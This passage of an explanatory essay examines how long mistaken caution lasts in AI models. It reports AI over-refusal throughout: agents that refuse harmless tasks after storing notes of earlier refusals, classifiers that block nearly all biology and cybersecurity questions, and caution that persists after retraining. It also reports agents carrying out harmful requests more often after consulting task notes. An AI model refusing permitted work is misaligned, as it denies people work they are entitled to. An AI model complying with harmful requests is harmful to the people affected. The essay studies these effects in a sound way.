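Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the notes, which covers how to finish a task but not when not to do it. A note about lighting something may be harmless in its original task but useful to an agent asked to start a fire. Agents were less safe when they consulted more notes at a time, and their safety continued to decline in tests of more than 800 steps.

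Experience made the agents less cautious here, but they needed that caution. The same kind of notes might help an overly cautious agent by making it more willing to act. These tests measured how often agents carried out harmful requests, so they don't show whether the notes also prevented needless refusals.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite effect within a single conversation. After completing 20 ordinary tasks, the seven models they tested handled harmful requests safely 9 to 52 percentage points more often than at the start. The ordinary requests contributed more to this improvement than the agent's own replies. Notes may have a different effect because they condense past work into advice on completing tasks, but neither team compared notes with conversation history under the same conditions.

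In real use, agents also receive harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory. When that experience included refusals, the agents later carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks, which the researchers interpret as over-refusal.

Notes about refusals could make an agent's mistaken caution persist. A note can record that the agent declined a request, but not what would have happened if it had complied. If the agent later consults that note for a harmless request with similar wording and refuses again, it will have two notes that support refusing. It is unknown whether this happens in practice, because the reported success rates combine all the harmless tasks.

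### What developers can find out

Developers can investigate refusals without putting anyone at risk, which a lender can't do with a refused loan. They can write harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many the model refuses. They can also have a test version answer a request that a deployed model refused, keep the answer from users, and ask experts to judge it.

Such a test is only partly informative, because experts can tell whether an answer contains dangerous information but not what the person who asked would have done with it. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from someone who is suicidal. Random checks could provide some evidence about what people do with the answers to low-risk requests, but they would be too dangerous for the riskiest requests.

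Published tests of over-refusal use requests where it is fairly clear whether the model should answer. In *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

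The index still gives more weight to refusals, and it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. A model could therefore score well and still be too cautious in these areas, where mistaken caution is probably hardest to identify.

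The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" but gives no percentage. For two earlier 2026 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported "very low rates" of over-refusal on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

Outside testers encountered far more caution in Fable 5. Anthropic ran it with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests, and an older model could answer instead when they flagged one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that the older model took over on about 8% of tasks in a composite test of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The testers' results and Anthropic's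 "very low rates" may both be right, because the classifiers reacted to scientific and technical subjects that those rates may not cover.

Even if a model rarely refuses harmless requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so 91% of its refusals are wrong. If it refused only 0.1% of harmless requests, about half of its refusals would still be wrong.

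A developer may know about such mistakes and accept them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. This differs from an uncorrected error because the company knows that some of the requests it blocks are harmless. It can't yet distinguish them from dangerous ones reliably enough.

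*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the earlier release, defends this choice. It argues that Anthropic would not have released the new model with weaker safeguards, so the realistic alternative to having the classifiers send about 5% of a user's requests to the older model is for that model to handle all of them. The commentary also urges Anthropic to lower the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

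Even when developers have found a mistake, retraining may not remove it. Plaut trained four open models to be safer on half of the ToolEmu tasks, then trained them on the same tasks to be more helpful. The method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of recorded attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to produce the one with the higher score. Plaut then tested the models on the other half of the tasks, using a different scoring model from the one used in training. The share of the safety gain that survived is

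$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where each $S$ is the safety score after that training. For example, if a model scored 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 2.5 after safety training alone, a share of 84% would mean a score of 2.26 after both.

The average share was 84%, ranging from 64% to 105% across models and settings. When Plaut reversed the order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained on average. A developer who trains a model to be helpful and finishes with safety training may therefore lose most of the gain in helpfulness.

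Much of the caution that remained may have been worth keeping. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After the training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

The caution lasted even though the training data included attempts recorded from 27 models, and so included helpful behaviour that the cautious models might never have tried themselves. Missing evidence therefore doesn't explain it. Plaut doesn't know the cause and hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Training for safety and helpfulness at once also failed to produce models that were both, although some of the recorded attempts were. The study used one benchmark and one training method, and none of its four models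 was close to the state of the art.

Some newer models are more cautious than earlier ones, and others are less. Anthropic reduced false alarms between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, though Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5, without its usual safeguards, helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic compared, and refused malicious requests least often.

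These comparisons report overall rates, which can improve even if particular mistakes remain. Nobody appears to have collected harmless requests that a deployed model refused and tested whether the same model, after more experience, or later versions still refuse them. How long mistaken caution lasts in deployed models is therefore unknown.
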